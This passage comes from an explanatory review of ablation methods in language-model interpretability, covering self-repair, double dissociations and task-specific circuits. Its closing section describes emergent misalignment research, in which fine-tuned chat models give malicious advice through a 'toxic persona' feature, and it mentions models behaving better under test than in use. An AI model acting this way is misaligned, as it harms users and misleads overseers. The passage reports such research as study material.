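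Rushing and Nanda also offered a speculative explanation for self-repair, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a running prediction of the next token. If a head doesn't perform its function, the signal that triggers that function is still in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups copied names. However, previous token heads and induction heads didn't seem to have similar backups.

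### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, and that the mechanism is already at work before any ablation. They studied how four models trained to follow instructions judge statements true or false: versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, a core of one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict.

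Instead of deleting the core's signal, Ahmad and colleagues turned it down by degrees. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, $m$ the midpoint between them and $\Delta = a' - a$. They set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

and call $\lambda$ the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which partner the model is reading, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

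At each dose, they measured what a later direction $r$ contributes to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there, and recorded how far the margin for the right verdict fell. Their claim is that this contribution follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept, $\text{own}_r$, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal, so it comes from information that reaches the direction by other routes. The slope, $\gamma_r$, is how much of the core's signal passes through the direction to the verdict, and with what sign. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a positive slope a relay and one with a negative slope a counterweight.

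Suppose a core contributes 3 to the margin, a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −2, and the contributions add. The table compares the counterweight with a part that contributes −1 until the dose falls below a quarter, and +1 after that.

| Dose λ | Core | Counterweight | Margin with counterweight | Switching part | Margin with switching part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
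| ½ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Removing the core's signal takes away a contribution of 3, but the margin falls only from 2 to 1. The counterweight appears to have changed its behaviour to compensate, although it followed the same rule throughout. The switching part gives the same result under deletion, so comparing only the intact and ablated models can't distinguish it from the counterweight, but halving the signal can.

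A counterweight can raise the margin even in the intact model. With own = 3 and γ = −2, it would contribute 1 in the intact model and 3 at dose 0. Researchers see this same increase when they find a backup head.

Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions from the weights alone, taking those that strongly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The core can influence 81 of these directions. Of those, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, comprising 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Another seven had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed significance. A reliable slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not that the response is linear.

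Each line was fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested against runs of the model at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, and the median error was at most 9% of a direction's range. Since the new doses lie between the old ones, another smooth curve might predict the results as well. Each direction also needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the predictions for Mistral were worse than a constant guess ($R^2$ of −0.41).

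The account also changes how to read ordinary ablations, because every replacement value corresponds to some dose. The unit in the earlier worked example outputs 6 when the answer is "yes" and 4 when it is "no". Replacing its output with the mean, 5, is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of −5 on "yes" prompts and +5 on "no" prompts, so zero ablation magnifies the signal fivefold on all prompts and also reverses it on the "yes" prompts. In real models the midpoint and the contrast vary from pair to pair, so the dose does too, and the experimenter doesn't choose it.

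### One cause or several

Ahmad and colleagues can explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda reported. If each prompt gets a different dose, the repair will vary from prompt to prompt even when every slope is fixed. This is a good argument, but they haven't shown that it accounts for the noise on ordinary text. Most sentences have no natural opposite to serve as a partner prompt, and the dose can't be defined without one.

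The evidence covers one task, read at one token, and the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. In the second task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The response is linear only between doses of −1 and 1 and levels off beyond that range. The directions were selected for a readable link to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other directions.

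They also tried to predict the slopes without running the models, by measuring how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which each direction reads the stream. This alignment had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the size of the slope. But it tracked a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well, and it doesn't give the slope's sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

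One audit found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Much of the gap probably comes from the different interventions. Swapping a neuron's value for its value on a nearly identical statement needn't shrink the residual stream, whereas replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text usually does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of their growth with normalisation frozen, so rescaling doesn't produce them.

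Other work supports the idea that the opposition exists before any damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream in intact models. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write in opposing directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (zero would mean unrelated directions). When they scaled a layer's contribution from zero to double its normal size, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing signal, though they caution that this effect may have a separate cause. They found no systematic opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, the model in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so such opposition can't be the general explanation for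 compensation.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A negative slope describes how a part responds but does not identify the mechanism. Copy suppression produces one, and so could a backup head that detects from the residual stream that a task has not been completed, though McDougall and colleagues found that the two kinds of head work differently. So the dose account may well be right that much of self-repair is the ordinary behaviour of parts that were already active, while Rushing and Nanda are right that several mechanisms produce it. The dose account would also resolve most of McGrath and colleagues' puzzle, because a counterweight can be useful in the intact model, as copy suppression is, and the repair is then a side effect.

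### Removing parts together

A researcher can reveal the repair, whatever its cause, by ablating the suspected backup along with the original part. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers and their eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

That test requires knowing which heads to suspect, because there are far too many combinations to try them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of all sizes. Testing only pairs would miss a backup that responds only when three heads have failed.

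Conditional co-ablation, the method that gives the paper its title, starts from a set of heads $S$ that the researcher already considers important. It ablates each other head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed, and scores the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid \text{intact})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's whole output distribution changes. A backup head has little effect until $S$ is removed, so its score is high. An irrelevant head scores about zero, and so does a head that matters equally with and without $S$. With the three name movers as $S$, computing the scores takes 284 measurements.

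Two heads interact if ablating both changes the output by something other than the sum of their separate effects, and larger sets can have further interactions of their own. If three heads are removed, a candidate head can interact with them in three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Comparing the candidate's effect on the output before and after the removal gives only the sum of all seven interactions, so it doesn't show which of the removed heads the candidate compensates for.

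On the Mary and John task, the method ranked a random documented backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, choosing sets at similar depth whose removal did similar damage. The figure fell to about 40%, which is below chance, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs reduced the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random figure varied widely.

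The evidence from other settings is weaker. Across twelve tests on four kinds of head, the rank correlation between a head's score and its contribution to the repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven. Adding the method's chosen heads to a circuit for continuing repeated text worked better than adding random heads in all eight other models, but better than adding the model's next-ranked induction heads in only five.

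Searching a model after removing a circuit does not always turn up a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. The researchers removed each circuit's connections and ran the same automated search on what was left. The circuits it found had close to zero faithfulness in all four models. The researchers point out that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over many more connections or appears only on different data.

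## Whether one capability can be damaged without another

Ablating enough of a network damages everything it does, so a drop in arithmetic scores shows little about arithmetic unless researchers also test other abilities. A part is specific to a behaviour if removing it harms that behaviour more than others. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients with brain damage and call it a dissociation. In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs task A and spares task B. A double dissociation, which Saha and colleagues scored, adds a second lesion that impairs B and spares A.

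A single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs task A but largely spares task B, is weak evidence that the tasks rely on different parts of the model, because A may be harder. Suppose a model scores 90% on three-digit addition and 95% on subject-verb agreement, and both tasks use the same neurons. Silencing a fifth of those neurons might lower addition to 50% and agreement to 93%, even though none of them is specific to arithmetic.

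### From two lesions to two mechanisms

A double dissociation rules that explanation out. Suppose both scores depend on a single quantity $r$, such as the number of working neurons, and each score rises with $r$. If the model does worse on task A after lesion 1 than after lesion 2, then lesion 1 left less of the quantity, so $r_1 < r_2$. If it does worse on task B after lesion 2 than after lesion 1, then $r_2 < r_1$. Both can't be true, so at least two quantities matter, and the lesions reduced them by different amounts. (The argument compares one task across two lesions. Comparing two tasks after one lesion would bring the problem of difficulty back.)

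Neuropsychologists have often gone further and concluded that normal performance relies on two separate modules, each specialised for one of the tasks. In *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to an article on developmental disorders, McClelland and Lupyan call this the standard logic of their field and warn against applying it uncritically to any disorder. It needs at least four more premises:

- The differences are real, and nobody picked them out of a large number of noisy lesions.
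- The damaged system is the intact system minus a part.
- The two tasks differ in the function of interest and in nothing else that matters.
- A part that matters more to one task than to another is there to perform that task.

Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, disputed the premise about noise. Damaging their network, which had one route and one mechanism, sometimes produced apparent double dissociations, which they attributed to the tails of an ordinary bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random a thousand times, a few lesions will by chance impair A much more than B, and a few will do the reverse. Reporting only those few gives a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists risk this error because they tend to publish cases of rare patients with very selective deficits. Ablation researchers can avoid it by choosing which units to remove using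 one set of examples, testing on another, and reporting every lesion.

Because of self-repair, a damaged network may not work like the intact one minus a part. If later attention heads compensate for a lesion on task B but not on task A, the lesion will look specific to task A even though both tasks used the missing part.

### A reading network without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, gave a counterexample to the premise that a part which matters more to one task than to another is specialised for that task. Patients with brain damage sometimes lose the ability to read abstract words but can still read concrete ones, or the other way round. Plaut used the kind of network he and Shallice had earlier damaged to imitate deep dyslexia. It learned to map a word's spelling to its meaning, represented as a set of semantic features, and concrete words had more features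 than abstract ones.

The network had feed-forward connections, which ran from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which fed the first rough meaning back through the network to clean it up. Lesioning the feed-forward connections impaired performance more on abstract words, and lesioning the recurrent connections impaired it more on concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes this to concrete words having more features, so the network made better use of the recurrent connections when processing them and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

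This requires very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose concrete words get 40% of their accuracy from the feed-forward connections and 60% from the recurrent ones, while abstract words get 70% and 30%.

| Lesion | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Half of the feed-forward connections | 80 | 65 |
| Half of the recurrent connections | 70 | 85 |

The results in this table show that reading draws on more than one quantity, but it would be wrong to infer a module for abstract words, because every connection serves both kinds of word. Plaut also found that random damage to the same set of connections could produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite problems need not have damage in different places.

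Defenders of the method can reply that the double dissociation correctly found two pathways in the network, and that only their labels were wrong. This concedes a lot, because the label is usually what the researcher wanted to establish.

Another reply concerns network size. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater damaged small networks trained on two tasks and considered how the dissociations might scale up to larger ones. Bullinaria later concluded that valid double dissociations do not arise in fully distributed networks, where every unit contributes to every task. If he is right, a valid double dissociation is evidence that a network has some internal division. Chater was more cautious, concluding that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure and that each case needs judging on its merits.

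### Transistors and video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a lesion experiment, as neuroscientists do on brains, on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked each time whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Most transistors mattered to all three games or to none, but removing some of them stopped only one game.

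If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the result is a perfect double dissociation, with no noise and no partial deficits. Yet the chip has no Donkey Kong module. Its designers finished it years before the game existed, and its transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that any program may use. The games dissociate because they happen to need different operations, none of which is specific to playing Donkey Kong.

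One reply is that three games are too few. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong out of three games, removing it would probably stop many programs out of a thousand, and those programs would have an operation in common. The remedy is to test many tasks and vary their surface features separately from the operations they require. The comparison with neural networks is also limited, because a game is a program stored in memory and the chip is a general-purpose machine that runs it, whereas a neural network's weights hold both. Training can shape part of a network for one kind of task, but no comparable process shapes the 6502. The chip example therefore shows that the inference can fail, but not how often it fails in trained networks.

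### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani tested specificity directly, on the same models and tasks they used to compare zero ablation with mean ablation. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that made this list in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task A loses when task B's circuit goes, the specificity gap for A is

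$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that removing A's own circuit harms A no more than removing another task's circuit does. Because the formula compares one task across several lesions, a difference in difficulty between tasks can't produce a gap by itself.

They did all this twice, first with whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and then with single MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, attribution patching with averaged gradients and a variant called relevance patching, which changes the rules for computing the gradients.

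| Unit and scoring method | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with means (points) | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, averaged gradients | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Components, relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, averaged gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

Circuits of components are consistent from one example to the next, but they are barely specific to their task. Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but the neurons that recur across examples make up only about 4% of those the method selects for any one example. Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, and neurons are too fine to characterise the task as a whole.

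The size of the circuits makes the component result less surprising. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and with averaged gradients each task's circuit contains roughly 19 to 24 of them. Zeroing most of a model's MLP blocks will wreck nearly any task, so there is little room for a gap. Circuits this large also leave at most seven blocks for the random control, which Li and Subramani meant to match to the circuit in both size and component type.

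Relevance patching picks more heads in the Gemma models, and the gaps rise to 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the two Llama models and Qwen3, the gaps stay between −1.0 and 1.1, so the average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from Gemma. The component circuits also depend on the scoring method at least as much as on the task. With averaged gradients, the circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56 on average (the units in both, divided by the units in either), while the circuits that the two methods find for the same task overlap by only 0.23.

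The neuron circuit for the Mary and John task is an exception, since removing it left accuracy unchanged. An extra experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which used sparse autoencoder features as the units, suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples did not change accuracy, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

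Otherwise the features behaved much like neurons. The average gap was 28.3% of a task's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, although the feature circuits had about a tenth as many units. With either kind of circuit, removing another task's circuit still lowered accuracy by 26% to 31% of its normal level on the four tasks with a gap.

### Neurons for four domains

Other researchers start from divisions that neuroscientists have found in the brain. Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a "localizer", which compares the brain's responses to two kinds of input, such as sentences and lists of non-words. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a localizer to find language-selective units in language models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, credit them with showing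 that these units have a causal role in language tasks, but describe the results for reasoning as mixed.

A localizer selects units by how they respond, but Morcos and colleagues found that in image classifiers a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. Mixed results could therefore mean either that the models have no separate units for reasoning or that the localizer selected the wrong ones.

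Han and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (whether an object floats, for example) and social reasoning (how someone feels after losing a competition). Every problem had a second version with a small change that altered the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They kept only the problems on which a model got both versions right.

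For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons that most supported the right answer, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Then they ran the model on a different task and set those neurons to the values they take on the twin of each problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. They didn't test a task on its own neurons, since damage there would be unsurprising.

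Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different ones.

| Domain | Tasks | Drop from the domain's own neurons | Drop these neurons cause in other domains | Drop in this domain from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
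| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The average of 25.9% is weighted toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers it to about 19%. The evidence for a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning is very strong, with large effects within each domain and very small ones between them. Social reasoning shows a difference in the same direction, but it isn't statistically significant (p = 0.074 for damage done to other domains and 0.146 for damage received from them), so the evidence for separate social neurons is weak.

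Several of the objections to double dissociations don't apply to this study. Han and colleagues report all the lesions, so they haven't selected only the extreme results. They use 46 tasks, so a label such as "formal reasoning" has to fit many different problems, which three video games could not test. But Plaut's objection still applies, because some other property that varies with domain, such as the kind of word the answer requires, might explain the division between neurons.

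Han and colleagues checked whether similar wording could explain the pattern. When they grouped the tasks by shared neurons, the four groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by prompt similarity scored at most 0.39. The check did not cover the wording of the answers, although the arithmetic tasks include versions written entirely in words.

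They also ran GPT-2 small as a baseline, because it can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on language and 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. Its neurons overlapped more within domains than across them, but the effect was about half as large as the weakest effect in the large models, and leaving out the language tasks nearly eliminated it.

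Han and colleagues conclude that the division depends on the model being able to do the tasks. The baseline shows that the method doesn't automatically produce four domains from these prompts, but it is weaker evidence that the division depends on ability. GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both twins, so attribution patching had little difference to trace and might have missed a division that existed. The comparison also covered only overlap and included no ablations.

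"Modular" is a strong word for this result, even in the large models. The average overlap between two tasks' top neurons was 12.9% within a domain (two language tasks, for example) and 3.0% across domains (a language task and a physics task). For lists of equal length, an overlap of 12.9% means that the tasks share about 23% of their top neurons, so most are different even within a domain.

### Grammar circuits and arithmetic circuits

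Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled the format of the tasks more closely. They tested five models of up to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. They gave the models the same arithmetic expressions in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). In another task, the models only had to spell out the expressions. The purely linguistic tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and naming the category of an item, such as "flower" for roses.

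Each circuit was the top 2.5% of the connections between components. To compare two tasks, Kisako and colleagues kept one task's circuit intact while the model worked on the other task, and gave every other connection its value from a corrupted prompt. The score is 1 if this restores the full model's performance and 0 if it does no better than the corrupted prompt. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

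| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words are practically interchangeable, which is good evidence that the arithmetic circuit doesn't depend on the notation. Neither circuit works for grammatical agreement. Kisako and colleagues interpret the results as showing that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate.

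The separation is much clearer in one direction than in the other. On sums in digits, the agreement circuit scores 0.24 and the sums' own circuit scores only 0.60, so the agreement circuit recovers 40% as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for naming categories recovers 59% as much as the arithmetic circuit does. Something in the linguistic circuits helps with arithmetic, perhaps components that are generally used to read the prompt. The spelling-out circuit also scores 80% as high on sums as the sums' own circuit, so at this size the circuits don't separate calculating from merely reading an expression. The spelling circuits transferred less when Kisako and colleagues used the smallest circuit for each task that scored above 0.85 on that task.

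They looked hardest for overlap between two parsing tasks, because linguists have long compared the nested structure of sentences with that of formulas. In one task, the model had to find the innermost phrase of a short sentence, and in the other, the part of a formula to calculate first. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on formulas, compared with 0.57 for the formula circuit. The formula circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. But the agreement circuit scored 0.31 on formulas, better than the sentence circuit, probably because the scoring counted only the first token of each answer. Scoring the whole answer lowered the agreement circuit's result.

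These experiments test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, so they don't establish a double dissociation. Two circuits could share nineteen of their twenty parts and each still fail on the other's task because it lacks the one remaining part that task needs. A successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence that two tasks share parts than a failed transfer is that they don't. Kisako and colleagues also caution that a few important shared connections could support several tasks even when the circuits have little in common.

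### How far the studies conflict

Li and Subramani write in their abstract that component circuits are not specific, while the title of Han and colleagues' paper describes a modular architecture. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design.

| | Li and Subramani | Han and colleagues | Kisako and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Components, then neurons | Neurons | Connections between components |
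| Model size | 2 to 4 billion | 24 to 123 billion | About 2 to 8 billion |
| Replacement value | Zero, with means as a check | Value on the twin problem | Value on a corrupted prompt |
| Part replaced | The circuit | The top neurons | Everything outside the circuit |
| Comparison | One task against five others | Same domain against other domains | One task's circuit on another task |

The kind of unit ablated matters most. When Li and Subramani changed it but kept the models, tasks and replacement value fixed, the gap went from 0.7 to 29.4 points. Like Han and colleagues, they found that the most important neurons are fairly specific.

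However, changing the unit also changed how much of the model they removed. In Gemma 2 2B, a neuron circuit contains about 0.9% of the neurons on average, while a component circuit contains most of the MLP blocks. Specificity declines as lesions grow, even when the unit stays the same. Li and Subramani's neuron gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they built the circuits from the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%. When Han and colleagues raised the share of ablated neurons in Qwen2.5-32B from 0.1% to 5%, the ratio of damage within a domain to damage across domains fell from 9 to 2.6. Nobody has compared components with neurons at equal levels of overall damage, which would show how much of the difference is due to the unit itself.

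The choice of replacement values affects the size of the damage more than its pattern. In Qwen2.5-32B, formal reasoning lost 32.9% within its domain when neurons took their values from the twin problem, 8.0% with means and 6.2% with zeros. With all three replacements, damage was larger within a domain than across domains. Values from the twin carry the wrong answer, so much of the damage is what Li and Janson call spoofing. The headline figure of 25.9% therefore measures how well these neurons can push a model towards a particular wrong answer, and it would be much smaller if the neurons were simply removed.

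Using twin problems could also hide shared parts because the replacement, like mean ablation, preserves whatever stays constant across the prompts. Zeroing a whole MLP block removes these constant contributions too. Han and colleagues' method is therefore good at finding neurons that distinguish one answer from another, but it tends to miss parts that every problem in a task requires.

Some of the remaining difference between the two studies comes from how they group tasks. Li and Subramani count any sharing between two tasks as evidence against specificity, while Han and colleagues count sharing within a domain as evidence for modularity. In Li and Subramani's study, the neuron circuits for the two sets of science questions had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.56, compared with at most 0.19 for any other pair of tasks. This overlap lowers both tasks' specificity gaps, but in Han and colleagues' study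 it would be evidence that the two tasks belong to one domain.

The effect of model size on specificity is unsettled. Small models already have specific neurons, so specificity doesn't require 24 billion parameters. Among Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of damage within domains to damage across them doesn't rise with size. It is 6.1 in the smallest model, 12.3 in one of the 32-billion-parameter models and 8.5 in the largest. But nobody has tested whether whole components are more specific in large models. Li and Subramani accept that their trade-off might disappear if a model has enough capacity to give each task its own stable circuit.

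### Shared parts as reusable machinery

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading of their results, in which training might produce general operations that many tasks reuse, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text. Overlap is a failure only if each task ought to have its own circuit. If tasks share general operations, the shared parts are worth studying themselves. In the microprocessor, for example, every program that adds uses the same adder.

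Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B: fourteen MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head in layer 4 gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, as heads often do when they have little effect. A head in layer 15 gave 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens that carried the problem: the names in the Mary and John task, the digits in addition, and the true and false values in Boolean logic. One would expect this of a reusable operation for picking out the relevant items. But Li and Subramani only observed where these heads attended, and they left the MLP blocks for later work.

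Many tasks can depend on the same part because they use the same operation, or because nothing works without that part, as every program on a computer needs the power supply. Earlier researchers tended to assume that shared parts meant shared operations. Merullo and colleagues (2024), for example, found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for the Mary and John task also served a task about the colours of objects. Li and Subramani point out that overlap between two related tasks can't show which explanation is right. If a part performs an operation, ablating it should harm the tasks that use the operation and spare the others. Han and colleagues' results fit this prediction at the level of neurons, where arithmetic and code share more with each other than either does with physical reasoning. Li and Subramani's component circuits mostly don't fit it, because ablating them harms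 unrelated tasks about as much as related ones.

If tasks combine reusable parts with a few parts of their own, removing only a task's own parts should damage that task and leave the others intact. Li and Subramani tested this by removing components that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's. It worked for addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components either damaged other tasks at least as much or barely affected the task itself. Li and Subramani suggest that these components may be noise from the scoring method, or may contribute to the task without being enough to support it alone.

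## Ablations aimed at the conduct of chat models

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with a known correct answer, such as "Mary" or the right sum, so the experimenter could score the model from its logits. Broader conduct has no single correct answer to check against. A chat model may flatter its users, recommend crimes, or behave better during a test than in ordinary use, and it can do any of these in thousands of different wordings. An experimenter who wants to ablate the source of such a tendency first has to decide what counts as an instance of it.

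### Prompts, judges and random directions

The usual way to find a direction for a tendency is to compare activations on two sets of prompts, one that elicits the tendency and one that doesn't. Anything else that differs between the sets ends up in the direction too. For example, if the prompts that look like tests are all long stories about invented companies and the others are short chats, ablating the direction also removes some information about length and fiction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) describes a direction built from more closely matched pairs of prompts, which present the same content once as a test and once as an ordinary conversation.

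Another language model usually grades the answers against written criteria, and it may mark gibberish as harmless. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are malicious before an intervention, and afterwards 10 are malicious, 30 are harmless and 60 are gibberish. The malicious share of all answers has fallen from 40% to 10%, but it is 25% among the readable answers, and the intervention has also damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

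Random directions are the natural control, but they can easily be too weak. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length. Ablating it removes almost nothing, so the ablation will look harmless compared with ablating any direction the model uses heavily. A fairer control changes the activation by as much as the real ablation does. In some experiments, Gurnee and colleagues dampened each activation along other directions that it strongly resembled, such as the model's activations on unrelated text, and matched the size of the change to that of the real ablation.

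### Persona features and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the internal change that causes this in GPT-4o, one of the company's chat models. (This is a different Wang from the one who traced the Mary and John circuit.) Earlier work had traced chat models' refusal of requests to a low-dimensional part of activation space.

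They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They gave each model 44 prompts and had GPT-4o grade the answers for intent to harm or control people and for promoting illegal or unethical acts. They replaced incoherent answers with newly generated ones and checked a sample of the high-scoring answers by hand.

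They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and graded the resulting answers. For the most promising features, they used the strongest intervention that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

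Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them less so. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. The researchers propose that the model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Consistent with this, a reasoning model that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

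Picking ten features out of a thousand by their effect will exaggerate that effect, and the study used the same 44 prompts to pick the features and to test them. Still, the same features suppressed misalignment in several separately fine-tuned copies, which is hard to attribute to chance. The change in the toxic persona feature's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

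"Misalignment" may not be one thing. On a broader set of prompts, adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did. No single feature matched the mixture of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models. These differences would not be visible from the overall score alone.

### Steering and ablation

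Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used these features for steering. They added a chosen multiple of a direction to every activation, using a negative multiple to suppress something. Ablation instead sets each activation's component along the direction to zero or to its average. Subtracting a large enough multiple pushes that component well past zero, which can suppress a behaviour that didn't depend on the direction.

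Suppose a model gives malicious answers whenever the readings along two directions, A and B, add up to more than 2. Both readings are 0 in the original model, and fine-tuning raises each to 3.

| Model | Intervention | A | B | Sum | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Original | Add 3 to A | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | None | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned | Ablate A | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
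| Fine-tuned | Subtract 6 from A | −3 | 3 | 0 | No |

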